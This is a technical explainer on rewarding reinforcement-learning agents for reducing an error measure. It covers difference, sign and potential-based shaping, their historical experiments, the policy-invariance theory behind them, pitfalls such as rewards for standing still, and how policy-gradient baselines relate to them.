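# Rewarding an agent for reducing its error: theory and failures of progress-based rewards

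## What it means to reward a change in error

A progress-based reward raises an agent's score when it gets closer to its goal and, in most versions, lowers the score when it moves away. A robot carrying something home, for example, might gain a point whenever it gets closer to home and lose one whenever it gets farther away. These rewards are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Designers use them because the score they care about often comes too late, or too rarely, to learn from.

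The *agent* is the system that learns. At each step it is in some *state* (where a robot stands, whether it holds anything) and takes an *action* (turn left, drive on). Its *policy* is the rule that gives, for each state, either one action or a probability for each possible action. After acting, the agent enters a new state and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. An *episode* is one run from start to finish.

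Learning means changing the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time, and "over time" needs a definition. The *return* from a given step on is the sum of the rewards from there, where a *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, shrinks the later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes on the next step, 0.9 a step later and 0.81 a step after that. With γ = 1, every reward counts in full however late it comes, and with γ = 0, only the reward on the next step counts. An agent that maximises return will accept a low reward now if later rewards make up for it, so a designer can predict little about the agent's behaviour from the reward for a single step.

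The *task reward* defines what the designer wants. It is often just 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise. An agent that has never finished has therefore seen only zeros, which give it no reason to prefer one action to another.

### The error measure, and five ways to pay for it

Rewarding progress requires a number that measures how far the current state is from the goal. This is the *error measure*, E, and lower is better. It could be a distance in metres or the count of parts still missing from an assembly. Numerical optimisation has a related term, *merit function*, for a single number used to judge whether a step was an improvement. Here the merit function is E, or −E if higher should mean better.

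A progress reward is based on the change in error along the agent's own path, which is the difference between the error before a step and the error after it. People sometimes call this change the "gradient" of the error. The term can mislead, because in most of machine learning a gradient is a derivative with respect to a model's adjustable parameters, and a progress reward doesn't require computing any derivative.

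Write E(t) for the error before a step and E(t+1) for the error after it. Five reward signals will come up again and again:

- The *level reward* is −E(t+1), minus the error just reached. It ignores where the agent came from.
- The *difference reward* is E(t) − E(t+1), the old error minus the new one. It is positive for a fall, negative for a rise, and in proportion to both.
- The *sign reward* is +1 if the error fell, −1 if it rose and 0 if it stayed the same.
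- The *gains-only reward* is the size of the fall when the error falls, and nothing when it rises.
- The *record reward* pays only when the error drops below its lowest value so far in the episode, and pays the amount by which it beats that value.

A toy example shows the differences. A robot starts with an error of 3. It can reduce the error to 0 (3→2→1→0), which ends the episode, or it can return to its starting point each time the error reaches 1, looping forever (3→2→1→3). The table gives the reward for each move.

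| Path | Move | Level | Difference | Sign | Gains-only | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3→2 | −2 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Direct | 2→1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Direct | 1→0, end | 0 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loop, first lap | 3→2 | −2 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loop, first lap | 2→1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loop, first lap | 1→3 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Loop, every later lap | 3→2 | −2 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
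| Loop, every later lap | 2→1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Loop, every later lap | 1→3 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The robot's only real decision is at error 1, where it either finishes or turns back. At that step, all five signals reward finishing more than turning back, so a robot that maximized only its next reward would finish under any of them. The signals favor different choices only when the return includes later laps.

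Going from error 1 back to error 3 undoes two steps of progress. The difference reward for this move is -2, but the sign reward is -1. The record column drops to zero after the first lap because the robot has already been at error 1. The record reward therefore depends on the robot's history as well as its position. Moving from 3 to 2 gives a reward of 1 the first time and 0 afterwards.

### A simulated creature that follows a smell

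The idea of learning from a change in payoff is older than the phrase "progress reward". An early and unusually clear example is Barto and Sutton's *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (1981), a technical report for the US Air Force. It describes a simulation of a simple creature in a field with a tree in the middle. The tree's smell weakens linearly with distance, and the strength of that smell is the creature's payoff, z. Four other landmarks, to the north, south, east and west, have different smells, which carry no payoff but indicate roughly where the creature is. Sutton and Barto published a journal version, *Landmark learning*, in Biological Cybernetics the same year.

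The creature's controller is a network with four output units, one for each compass direction. A numerical weight connects each landmark's smell to each direction, and after every move the weight from landmark i to direction j changes by

c · [z(t) − z(t−1)] · yⱼ(t−1) · xᵢ(t−1)

Here c is a learning rate, yⱼ is 1 if the creature has just moved in direction j and 0 otherwise, and xᵢ is the strength of landmark i's smell at that moment. If the creature is near the north landmark, moves south, and finds the tree's smell stronger, the weight from "north landmark" to "go south" grows in proportion to the increase. If the smell weakens instead, the weight shrinks in the same proportion.

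So the rule uses both the sign and the size of the change. The smell weakens linearly with distance, so as long as the creature is close enough to smell the tree, a rise in z is proportional to the fall in distance, and the bracket in the formula is the difference reward times a constant. The environment provides only the current strength of the smell, and the learning rule does the subtraction. A designer who uses a difference reward today puts that subtraction in the reward instead.

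The network also has a second set of weights, which make the creature continue in its current direction regardless of landmarks. These learn from the same difference in smell, but Barto and Sutton limited them to a very small range, from 0 to 0.005, and gave them a fast learning rate. One reasonably large improvement raises such a weight to its maximum, and one comparable setback returns it to zero, so the weights mostly reflect whether the smell improved or worsened, not by how much. The creature therefore keeps doing what it is doing while things improve and does something else when they get worse, a strategy the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge called "Run and Twiddle". Barto and Sutton note that some bacteria move towards food in a similar way.

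The method worked well on its small problem. After training, Barto and Sutton removed the tree and its smell and put the creature in a place it had never visited, and it went straight to where the tree had been. Then they swapped the east and west landmarks in the original field. The learned weights now led the creature away from the tree, so the smell weakened, and the falling payoff changed the weights until they led it toward the tree again. They point out that it would not have relearned without the tree's smell. When they added noise to the smell, the creature's first approach to the tree was much worse, but after about 1,100 steps it approached the tree directly under the same noise.

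In the same report, Barto and Sutton identify a problem with any reward based on a difference. Comparing z(t) with z(t−1) is informative about the last action only if both values come from the same payoff function. If the situation changes between the two steps and a different payoff function applies, the difference mixes the effect of the action with the effect of the change. They give two remedies. One is to switch learning off for the step at which the situation changes. The other is to train a second unit to predict the payoff for the current situation, and to compare the actual payoff with that prediction instead of with the previous payoff. The creature in the field needed neither remedy, because a smell varies smoothly from place to place.

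Barto and Sutton say that removing the input term from their general learning rule leaves essentially the rule in ALOPEX, an earlier search method that Harth and Tzanakou published in 1974. ALOPEX could climb towards a higher payoff but could not associate different actions with different situations.

### Progress estimators on real robots

Maja Matarić applied the idea to physical robots in her MIT doctoral thesis, *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior* (1994). She argues that a robot in a noisy, crowded room cannot learn a complicated job from one reward at the end, but that it usually doesn't have to, because rough estimates of progress are available along the way. She calls a function that turns such an estimate into reward a *progress estimator*. She also published a conference paper on reward design, *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (1994).

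The thesis defines two kinds of progress estimator. A two-valued estimator gives a positive number when the robot makes progress and a negative number when it doesn't, so standing still gets the same negative number as going backwards. A three-valued estimator gives a positive number for progress, a negative number for regress and zero otherwise. With the values +1 and −1, the three-valued form is the sign reward. Both kinds are active only under particular conditions. For example, an estimator for getting home runs only while the robot is carrying something.

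Matarić expected several benefits from rewarding progress, including that lucky accidents would mislead a robot less. For example, a robot carrying a puck might enter the home area by accident while steering around obstacles, and receive the reward for getting home. It would then associate obstacle avoidance with success and need many more trials to unlearn that. If the robot also receives a steady reward for every reduction in its distance from home, the accidental reward has less influence on what it learns. Steady rewards also reduce the effect of sensor errors that occasionally trigger a wrong reward.

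*Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (Matarić, 1996) describes immediate reinforcement as a weak version of an error signal, "using only the sign of the error but not the magnitude". In learning control, by contrast, the system sees the gap between what it did and what it should have done. Matarić's thesis says that learning is fastest when signals have both sign and magnitude, and the 1996 paper suggests weighting the reward by the progress made, which is a step from the sign reward towards the difference reward.

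Even with the magnitude restored, a reward is not a full error signal. Barto and Sutton had already pointed out that an error signal for a network with several outputs gives the size and direction of each output's error, whereas a reward is one number for the whole action. With a perfect difference reward, the robot still learns only that its last move brought it 40 centimetres closer to home. It has to try other moves to find out whether one would have brought it 60 centimetres closer.

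The main experiment in the thesis used up to four small wheeled robots with grippers to find pucks and bring them to a home area. Matarić built in the basic behaviours, and each robot had to learn when to wander, go home, disperse (move away from other robots) or rest. Four yes-or-no conditions described its situation: whether it had a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was near and whether it was "night", a rest period set by an internal clock. The 16 possible situations and 4 behaviours make a table of 64 entries.

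Matarić compared three reward schemes, with twenty trials of 15 minutes for each:

- The delivery-only scheme paid for one thing, dropping a puck at home. It used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state.
- The event scheme also paid for grasping a puck and for being at home when night ended, and it charged for dropping a puck elsewhere or waking up elsewhere. Its learning rule was plain addition: for each situation, total up what each behaviour has earned and prefer the one with the highest total.
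- The progress scheme kept the event rewards and the addition rule and added two progress estimators. A three-valued one, active while the robot carried a puck, tracked distance from home. A two-valued one, active when another robot was close, rewarded the robot for increasing the distance between them.

She scored the robots by the share they had learned of a correct policy, a table she had worked out by hand from earlier foraging runs. They learned at most a third of it with delivery-only reward, at least half (about 60% on average) with the event scheme, and at least two thirds with the progress scheme.

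The jump from a third to 60% is little evidence about progress rewards, since no progress estimator was involved and the algorithm changed along with the reward. Comparing the event scheme with the progress scheme is more informative because they share a learning rule. However, the progress estimators both supplied reward and cut a behaviour short when it was making no progress, so that the robot tried another. Matarić counts this pressure to explore among their advantages, and it probably is one, but it means that some unknown part of the improvement came from better-timed switching rather than from the reward. The score also measures agreement with a table, not the number of pucks delivered.

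The pattern within the results is better evidence than the averages that the progress signal helped. Learning converged quickly in situations that involved carrying a puck, where the homing estimator was active, even though delays in the radio positioning system often made the robots' estimates of their own location wrong. Learning was slower in situations that involved looking for pucks, which had no progress estimator, and the values tended to fluctuate at first.

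The data also give a small reason for caution, because the progress reward did not always favour one behaviour. When a robot without a puck met another robot, the estimator measured the distance between them, so any movement away earned the reward. Homing and wandering therefore often did as well as dispersing, and the preferred behaviour kept changing. This did no harm here, since Matarić considered the alternatives equally effective in this case.

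The landmark network and the addition rule both credited a change to whatever the agent was doing at the time, and neither estimated a return. An agent that maximises return also counts every later rise and fall.

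## What the rewards add up to over an episode

When an agent's reward at each step is the change in its error, most of the terms cancel as the rewards add up. The remaining sum depends on the discount factor and on whether that factor also appears inside the reward.

Take difference rewards without discounting (γ = 1) over a run of T steps:

[E(0) − E(1)] + [E(1) − E(2)] + … + [E(T−1) − E(T)] = E(0) − E(T)

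Over an episode, each error between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the total reward is the starting error minus the final error. Two routes with the same starting and final errors earn the same total, however long they take and however far they stray. The toy robot from the previous section, which starts at error 3 and can either finish or keep turning back at error 1, earns 3 for arriving and 0 for each full lap.

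With γ below 1, the cancellation is incomplete. E(1) counts against the agent at full weight on the first step and in its favour at weight γ on the second, which leaves −(1−γ)E(1). The same happens to each later error, with one more factor of γ each time. If the run ends at zero error, or never ends and the error stays bounded (below some fixed limit), difference rewards total

E(0) − (1−γ) · [E(1) + γE(2) + γ²E(3) + …]

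The square bracket is the discounted sum of the errors, so maximising difference rewards means minimising discounted error. The return from the level reward is the negative of the same sum. The two rewards therefore rank all policies in the same order from a given start, even though their values at each step differ. The weights (1−γ), (1−γ)γ, (1−γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the total is the starting error minus a weighted average of all later errors, in which early errors count most.

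*Potential-based shaping* puts the discount factor into the reward itself. Its reward for a step is E(t) − γE(t+1). Now the first step contributes −γE(1), the second contributes +γE(1), and they cancel exactly. After T steps the total is

E(0) − γᵀE(T)

The last term is zero if the run ends at zero error, and it shrinks to zero in an endless run with bounded error. In both cases every policy earns exactly E(0).

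The toy robot takes three steps to complete each lap of the loop, so at γ = 0.9 each lap's discounted reward is 0.9³ = 0.729 times that of the lap before. The total over endless laps is therefore the first lap's reward divided by 1 − 0.729 = 0.271.

| Reward | Direct path 3→2→1→0 | First lap 3→2→1→3 | Endless loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 | 1 + 0.9 − 1.62 = 0.28 | about 1.03 |
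| Potential-based | 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3.0 | 1.2 + 0.99 − 1.377 = 0.813 | 3.0 |

The difference reward gives the robot a much higher total for arriving than for circling forever. The potential-based form gives the same total for both, so it is useless as the only reward. Designers add it to a task reward, where the equal totals are an advantage because a bonus that is the same for every policy cannot change which policy is best.

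### Hunger as an error measure

The difference reward also appears in neuroscience. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) wanted to explain where an animal's rewards come from. They built on drive-reduction theory, an older idea in psychology that an outcome is rewarding because it meets a bodily need.

Their model treats the state of the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each variable that the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature. Each variable has a set point, and the *drive*, D, measures how far the body is from all its set points together. An outcome that takes the body from state H(t) to state H(t+1) earns

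D(H(t)) − D(H(t+1))

This is the difference reward with the drive D as the error. Keramati and Gutkin make D curved, so the same meal gives a hungrier animal more reward.

Their main result is the discounted total derived above. If γ is below 1, the behaviour that collects the most discounted reward also minimises the discounted sum of deviations, so an animal that only pursues reward will keep its body stable. If γ = 1, only the first and last states affect the total, and an animal could let its temperature swing dangerously without reducing its total reward, as long as it recovered later.

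Keramati and Gutkin compare this to an hour's hill walk between fixed drop-off and pick-up points, where height stands for drive. A walker who cares more about the near future heads straight down and stays at the bottom for as long as possible. For a walker who weighs every moment equally, each climb cancels a descent, so all routes are equally good. They conclude that animals need to discount future rewards to stay stable.

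They also simulated an experiment on alcohol tolerance. Ethanol lowers an animal's body temperature, but when a cue regularly came before the injection, the drop faded over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. In the simulation, an agent that perceives the cue either starts a warming response or does nothing, and ethanol follows an hour later. The value of each choice is the discounted sum of drive reductions over the next 24 hours. The agents gradually learned to warm up in advance. If body temperature is back to normal after those 24 hours, both choices total zero without discounting, so the agents prefer to warm up only if γ is below 1.

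The argument that stability requires discounting depends on the assumption that reward is a *change* in drive. If an animal instead experienced the drive itself as a penalty at every moment (a level reward), it would have a reason to stay near its set points even without discounting.

### When shaping leaves the task unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when a designer can add a reward to a task without changing which policies are best. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its *potential*, and add to the task reward

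F = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

The shaped task then has exactly the same optimal policies as the original one. With Φ = −E, F is E(t) − γE(t+1).

The totals above already suggest why, since every policy gets the same bonus. The usual proof uses *Q-values*. The optimal Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which R is the task reward, s′ is the next state, and the average covers all the places the action might lead:

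Q(s, a) = average of [R + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out the steps. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the average and subtract it again. After regrouping:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first three terms in the bracket are the shaped reward, so this is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, and Q(s, a) − Φ(s) solves it. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the Q-value of every action in state s, so the best action stays the best. The same identity holds for the Q-values of any fixed policy, so a slightly suboptimal policy falls short of optimal by the same margin in both tasks. If γ = 1, there must also be a final state with zero potential and no further rewards, and every policy must reach it.

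The theorem doesn't cover the plain difference reward when γ is below 1. Suppose a robot starts at error 1 and earns a task reward of 1 for finishing. To finish, it must take a detour on which the error jumps to 9, stays there for two more steps and then drops to 0. At γ = 0.9, the task reward on the fourth step is worth 0.73 and the difference rewards on the detour total −1.44. The sum is −0.71, so the robot does better by never moving, which earns 0. With potential-based shaping, the detour and standing still both earn 1 from the shaping term, so the task reward makes finishing the better choice.

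Ng and colleagues also claim a converse to the theorem, that any other transformation of the reward, apart from scaling it up or down and adding a constant, "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". An MDP, or Markov decision process, formally describes a task by its states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. They mean that for every added reward that is not potential-based, there is some environment and some task reward for which it makes a wrong policy optimal. Such a reward need not spoil the particular task a designer has in mind. For example, the toy robot's difference reward at γ = 0.9 is not potential-based, but it still favours finishing.

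A designer who knows the transition probabilities has more freedom. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that in an endless discounted task, an added reward doesn't change which policy is optimal if its average is the same for every action in every state, even if it isn't potential-based.

Most designers know only part of how the environment works. They might know that a robot can't jump across the room, but not where the walls are. The original converse assumes that nothing is known, so any state might follow any other. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, extended it to designers who know that certain transitions are impossible. Potential-based shaping remains the only added reward that is safe in all the remaining environments, provided that the agent might be able to choose between any two states that could come next. They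 compare this shaping to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed to get from one point to another doesn't depend on the path. A few months earlier, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, had characterised all the reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

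These results assume that the potential stays fixed during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) contrasts this assumption with modern systems whose guidance changes as they learn.

### Shaping as a first guess

If shaping doesn't change the best policy, it can only help by changing how the agent learns. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) identified exactly what shaping changes in Q-learning, the algorithm Matarić used for her delivery-only robots. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

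Wiewiora considers two learners that go through the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards and starts from some table of estimates Q₀. The other receives only the task reward, but starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). On the first update, the gap between target and current estimate is as follows:

- With shaping: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max Q₀(s′, a′) − Q₀(s, a)
- With the raised start: r + γ · max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s)

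These are equal, because Φ(s′) is the same for every next action and can come out of the maximum, so both estimates change by the same amount. The same argument applies to every later update, so the two tables always differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for all actions in a state, so the two learners also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values with one another, as nearly all common methods do.

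For a learner with a table of Q-values, potential-based shaping amounts to an initial guess of each state's value. With Φ = −E and a table that starts at zero, the toy robot effectively begins with estimates of −3 at error 3, −2 at error 2 and −1 at error 1. For such learners, Wiewiora advises setting the starting values directly instead of shaping. Shaping might still help when the states are continuous and there is no table.

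The ideal potential Φ(s) is the highest return available from s. With this potential, the best action in each state earns a shaped reward of 0 on average and any worse action earns less, so the agent no longer needs to look ahead. Ng and colleagues approximated it in a grid where each step earned a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction about 80% of the time. According to Klassen's slides, they divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to get roughly the expected number of steps, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

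Wiewiora notes that if the starting Q-values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal even once. If they're too high and the environment is deterministic, the time is only polynomial. A learner with high estimates gets less than it predicted from whatever it tries, so it moves on to something new, while a learner with low estimates can keep repeating the first action that does better than its estimate. A potential of −E risks starting the learner too low in any task where the true returns are never negative.

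### Potentials left over when a run stops

The potential-based total contains the term −γᵀE(T), which disappears only if the episode ends at zero error or never ends. Many training episodes meet neither condition, because designers usually stop them after a fixed number of steps.

Grześ shows that the potential left over at the end of an episode can change which final state an agent prefers. In his example, an agent chooses between two final states. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent chooses from a state with zero potential, so with shaping it earns 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second. It therefore prefers the first state, which has no task reward, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

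His remedy is to set the potential to zero at whatever state a run stops in, even if it stops because of a time limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. For the toy robot with a limit of three steps, one lap of the loop would normally earn 0.813. Under Grześ's rule, the last move (from error 1 back to error 3) earns +1 instead of −1.7, and the lap totals 3.0, the same as reaching the goal. All policies again earn the same total, but the robot is rewarded for a move that increases its error.

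Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, treat time limits differently, setting the potential to zero when the task ends but keeping its usual value when time runs out. If a learner counts nothing after the cut-off, as in Grześ's sums, the leftover can change the ranking of policies, so the potential has to be zero. If the learner adds its own estimate of the rewards that would have followed, it makes sense to keep the potential. The leftover is also small when runs are long. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, it is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

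When the potential is −E, the final step before a real ending gives a shaping reward equal to the whole remaining error, whether the agent reaches the goal or has a fatal accident. Khabibullaev and Dandekar studied this in small grid worlds where agents had to find the single gap in a line of lava. With straight-line distance as the error (scaled to start at 1), an agent halfway to the goal earns about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Dying is still never optimal, because both endings earn the same shaping total and only the goal earns the task reward. But agents haven't learned that early in training, when the straight-line potential more than doubled deaths in lava. The reward for dying may not be the only cause, since straight-line distance also draws agents towards the lava when the gap is off to one side.

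### Paying an agent to stand still

Potential-based shaping with Φ = −E also rewards an agent for doing nothing. At γ = 0.9, a robot that stays at error 3 earns 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3 per step, while one that stays at error 1 earns only 0.1. In general, the reward for staying put is (1−γ)E per step, so the agent earns more the farther it is from the goal. The discounted rewards for staying at error 3 forever add up to 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3, the same total as for reaching the goal from there.

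Even a small retreat can earn a positive reward. Moving from error 3 to error 3.3 earns 3 − 0.9 × 3.3 = 0.03, and moving back earns 3.3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.6. A robot that shuffles back and forth between the two therefore receives only positive rewards.

This can confuse a designer as well as an agent. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, where the error starts at 1 and γ = 0.99, an agent that stands at the start for all 324 steps collects 3.24 in shaping rewards before discounting. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects about 2: 1 for progress, 0.1 from the term that rewards standing still, and 0.94 for the task. The idle agent therefore looks better on a chart of undiscounted reward. With discounting, the agent that reaches the goal collects about 1.8 and the idle agent just under 1.

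A simple change is to add a constant c to the potential everywhere except at final states. Each ordinary step then earns (1−γ)c less, and the final step earns c less. This lowers the total reward by c for every policy that reaches a final state or runs forever, so the ranking of those policies doesn't change. For the toy robot, c = 3 gives a potential of 3 − E. The robot now gets 0 for standing at error 3 and −0.2 for standing at error 1. It gets 0.9 for moving from 3 to 2 and 0.8 for moving from 2 to 1. The last step, into the goal, gives −2 because the potential falls from 2 to 0. With a task reward of 1 for finishing, the robot's total reward for that step is −1.

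*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) studies how to choose the constant by looking at the first update of a Q-value that starts at Q₀. The target is the shaped reward plus γQ₀, so the estimate rises only if the shaped reward is above (1−γ)Q₀. With Q₀ = 0, any positive shaped reward makes an action look better than the untried alternatives, so a robot that stands still first and gets a positive reward for it may keep standing still.

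They scale the potential to run from 0 to 1, so that standing still never pays, and then shift it to change every ordinary reward by

b = (1−γ)Q₀ − r

where r is the task reward for an ordinary step. This offset cancels the influence of both the starting estimates and the constant task reward, so the sign of an early update depends mostly on whether the potential rose or fell. It can't get every sign right. With a positive potential, a small enough improvement still earns a negative reward, just as a small enough retreat earns a positive one when the potential is negative. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem with potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal, and they used these in all their main experiments.

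The experiments used a grid world with a reward only at the goal and starting Q-values of −1, 0 and 1. For each starting value, only the matching offset led to the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps. This strongly supports the analysis, but in an easy setting, because the potential came from the exact distance to the goal.

The results were worse when every step gave a reward of −1. With γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 0, the matching offset lowers every potential by 20, which raises each ordinary reward by 1. Ending the episode then brings a large reward, even if the time limit ends it far from the goal. Training runs either succeeded very quickly or failed completely, and in some the agent got stuck returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out. This problem didn't appear when Müller and Kudenko replaced the table with a neural network on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered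 car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley and every step again gives −1. An offset of 1 worked best there.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar used a constant offset to test whether the reward for standing still was causing some of their agents to get stuck in loops. These agents saw only a 5×5 patch of the grid around them and never learned to cross a wall with a single gap, even though their potential used the true shortest path. Shifting the potential turned the reward for standing still into a penalty, but the agents still got stuck, so that reward alone cannot explain the loops.

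## How policy-gradient learning uses the change in error

Q-learning estimates how good each action is, and the policy follows from the estimates. A *policy-gradient* method adjusts the policy directly. The policy's probabilities depend on parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and the method moves these parameters a small step in the direction it estimates will raise the expected return. The change in error multiplies a derivative with respect to these parameters.

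### The REINFORCE estimator

Let π(a|s) be the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and let θ stand for all its parameters. Each possible run ξ has a probability p(ξ), which depends on θ, and a total reward R(ξ), which doesn't. The expected total is J = Σ p(ξ)R(ξ), so its gradient is

∇J = Σ ∇p(ξ) · R(ξ)

The agent can't go through every possible run, but it can sample runs by following its policy. Since ∇p = p · ∇log p, the sum becomes an average over such samples:

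∇J = Σ p(ξ) · ∇log p(ξ) · R(ξ) = average of [∇log p(ξ) · R(ξ)]

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, its actions and its transitions. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the terms for the actions depend on θ. The agent therefore needs to know its own policy but not how the environment works. The lecture notes *Policy Gradient Methods* add a refinement: an action can't affect rewards that came before it, so each action's term needs only the rewards that follow. With G(t) for the return from step t on, the estimate from one run is

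sum over t of ∇log π(a(t)|s(t)) · G(t)

Actions with a high return become more likely, and actions with a negative return become less likely.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, called this family of algorithms REINFORCE. In his basic version, a network produces a random output, receives a reward r, and changes each weight by

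α · (r − b) · e

Here α is a learning rate, e is the derivative of the log-probability of the output with respect to that weight, and b is a *baseline*, a number that doesn't depend on the chosen output. Williams proved that if all weights share one constant learning rate, the average update is α times the gradient of expected reward. He also gave a version for runs of several steps with a single reward at the end. This version multiplies that reward by the sum of the e terms from all the steps.

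### Why a baseline leaves the average unchanged

In any state s, the baseline's contribution to the average update is

average of [∇log π(a|s) · b] = b · Σ π(a|s) · ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s) = b · ∇Σ π(a|s) = b · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so changes in them sum to zero, even when every change is multiplied by the same baseline. The baseline can differ between states and can depend on everything that happened earlier in the run.

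Williams had no analysis to show which baseline works best, but he reported a general belief that comparing each reward with an estimate based on past rewards improves performance. One such estimate is a running average, in which the new average is m times the last reward plus (1 − m) times the old average. At the extreme of m = 1, the baseline is simply the last reward. If the reward is −E, the update then multiplies e by

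−E(t+1) − (−E(t)) = E(t) − E(t+1)

This is the difference reward. It was therefore already a special case of a standard baseline in 1992.

The 1981 rule that trained Barto and Sutton's simulated creature lacked a term that REINFORCE includes. The rule multiplied the change in payoff by the strength of a landmark's smell and by y, which was 1 for the direction the creature had just taken and 0 for the others. For a simple unit that outputs y = 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, REINFORCE with the old payoff as its baseline uses the same product, but with y − p in place of y. Subtracting the old payoff affects only the noise in REINFORCE's updates, because y − p averages zero. In the 1981 rule it also affects the average direction in which the weights move, because the average of y is not zero.

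### From the next error to the final error

For a run that stops at step T, the return from step t under difference rewards is

G(t) = E(t) − (1−γ) · [E(t+1) + γE(t+2) + … ] − γᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹ · E(T)

where the bracket runs up to E(T−1). As before, this is the current error minus a weighted average of the errors to come. The current error was already fixed when the agent chose its action, which makes E(t) a baseline whatever the discount factor. The weighted average is the only part that can influence the expected gradient, and γ decides which errors count in it.

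At γ = 0, all the weight is on the next error, so G(t) = E(t) − E(t+1). The level reward gives −E(t+1). The two differ only by the baseline E(t), so they produce the same expected update for the same visited states. In both cases the agent acts greedily, shifting probability towards whatever action most reduces the expected error one step later. It never learns to take a detour on which the error first rises, because the return does not include the later fall.

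At γ = 1, all the weight is on the final error, and G(t) = E(t) − E(T). Dropping the baseline E(t) leaves every action in the run with the same number, −E(T). The expected gradient is then the same as in Williams's version for several steps, with a single final reward of −E(T) and no progress rewards. So adding difference rewards at every step of an undiscounted task gives the agent no new preference between actions. The level reward sets a different objective, because it adds up to minus the sum of all the errors and so penalises high error at every step.

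Between these extremes, in a run that never ends or ends at zero error, the difference return is E(t) plus (1−γ) times the level return. The two expected gradients point the same way, but at γ = 0.99 the one from difference rewards is a hundredth as large. Someone who switches from level to difference rewards without raising the learning rate could wrongly conclude from the smaller steps that the new reward is worse. If there is also a separate task reward, the switch cuts the error term's weight relative to it by the same factor of 100.

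### How much noise the subtraction removes

Equal averages can hide very unequal noise. Suppose an agent starts with an error of 10 or 100, with equal probability, and has two actions, one that lowers the error by 1 and one that raises it by 1. A single parameter sets the probability of the good action through the logistic function, and at present both actions have probability 0.5. The derivative of the log-probability is then +0.5 for the good action and −0.5 for the bad one. At γ = 0, the four equally likely samples of the gradient are as follows:

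| Starting error | Action | Sample from level reward | Sample from difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Good | −9 × 0.5 = −4.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 10 | Bad | −11 × −0.5 = 5.5 | −1 × −0.5 = 0.5 |
| 100 | Good | −99 × 0.5 = −49.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 100 | Bad | −101 × −0.5 = 50.5 | −1 × −0.5 = 0.5 |

Both columns average 0.5, the true gradient. With the difference reward, every sample is correct. With the level reward, the standard deviation is about 35.5, and half the samples have the wrong sign. The agent would have to average about 5,000 samples just to reduce the noise to the size of the gradient.

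A constant baseline helps much less than the difference reward. Subtracting the average reward of −55 reduces the standard deviation only to 22.5, because the baseline is too low for runs that start at 10 and too high for runs that start at 100. A baseline that depends on the state can do as well as the difference reward, and many policy-gradient systems train a second network to supply one. In those systems, the difference reward mostly saves the time that the second network would need to learn how large the error is.

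The subtraction doesn't remove the noise from later actions. Suppose the same agent takes ten steps and γ = 1, so the return after its first action includes nine further random moves. The first action's sample still averages 0.5, but its standard deviation is 1.5 with difference rewards, compared with about 35.6 with a single final reward of −E(T).

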